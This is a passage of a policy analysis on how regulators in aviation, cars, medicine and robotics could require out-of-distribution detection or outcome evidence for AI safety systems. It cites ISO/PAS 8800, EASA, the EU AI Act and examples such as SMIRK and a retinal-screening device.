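Some argue that rules should state the goal and leave the means to the maker, because AI has many uses and changes quickly. The drafters of ISO/PAS 8800 gave this reason for not setting detailed requirements. When EU legislators dropped the binding template, they similarly argued that makers need flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organization. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mainly provided more time. On that view, a further duty to fit a detector would make the problem worse. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes general tests of what counts as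 appropriate, state-of-the-art protection, with stricter controls where the risk is higher.

Those who want more explicit rules complain that makers can't tell what will satisfy a regulator. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA sets high-level objectives but gives developers limited guidance on defining the ODD and tracing it through to the network. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as saying that calling a system "AI" does not justify a lower level of control. The association considers systems that nobody can understand or track unsuitable. Its position supports strict, checkable duties in general, though OOD detection would not make a network easier to understand.

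None of them proposes that the law prescribe a particular algorithm, and the results would not support one, because the best method in Sun and colleagues' comparison changed with the test images. Regulators can realistically either ask for OOD detection without prescribing a method, as EASA does, or specify only the safety outcome.

A rule that sets only an outcome is hardest to apply to aircraft, because testing cannot confirm the strictest failure targets. For this reason, aviation regulators already set rules for how companies develop ordinary software, and asking for OOD detection continues that practice. But DA-02 sets no detection rate, so an applicant could fit a poor detector and still satisfy its wording, and only the safety assessment would reveal the weakness.

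In cars, a monitoring function that a rule requires by name can still do harm. SMIRK's autoencoder would have passed an inspection that checked only whether it rejected unfamiliar objects, but it also rejected many correct detections of a road worker. A duty to detect unfamiliar inputs would not have helped with Waymo's school bus problems, because the cars recognized the buses.

The outcome approach also has a weakness, because even a large fleet would need many years to demonstrate a very low failure rate. A regulator that waits for that evidence exposes the public to a system that is still being tested. The Omnibus partly addresses this by allowing EU countries to authorize real-world trials of AI in cars, aircraft and machinery, under a plan agreed with the authorities. Such trials could show how well a monitor works on real roads before approval, but they would be far too short to demonstrate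 a very low failure rate.

A better rule would require evidence about unfamiliar inputs, but would let makers leave out a detector if they showed that another measure worked better. Makers would explain how the system handles such inputs, and report the error rate among the outputs it accepts and the share of correct outputs it rejects. They would report both figures for the groups most at risk, using test inputs that someone else had chosen. With these figures, an inspector would have seen SMIRK's problem with the road worker.

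In medicine, an outcome rule can achieve much of this, because a trial with several hundred patients can measure how many cases of a common disease a device misses. The regulator would have to require makers to include patients the device refuses to assess in the results. Requiring a quality check would achieve less. The system at the Indian health centre had such a check, but the check accepted most of the eyes whose images human readers found unusable.

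But trials reveal little about rare diseases. If a disease affects one person in 1,000, there is a 43% chance that a trial of 852 people includes nobody who has it. The maker would have to test the device on photographs collected specially for such diseases. It might well find that a detector rejects too many other patients' photographs to be worth adding, but the regulator would then at least know about the gap.

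The maker of a robot arm behind a light curtain could explain in a sentence how it handles unfamiliar objects, because the curtain reacts to any object. The maker of a household robot would find this much harder. On a real arm, the SAFE monitor did only modestly better than chance on new tasks, so a law that merely required a monitor could allow weak ones into homes. If the maker had to publish its results on unfamiliar tasks, an authority could restrict the robot to the tasks on which its monitor and fallback had worked.
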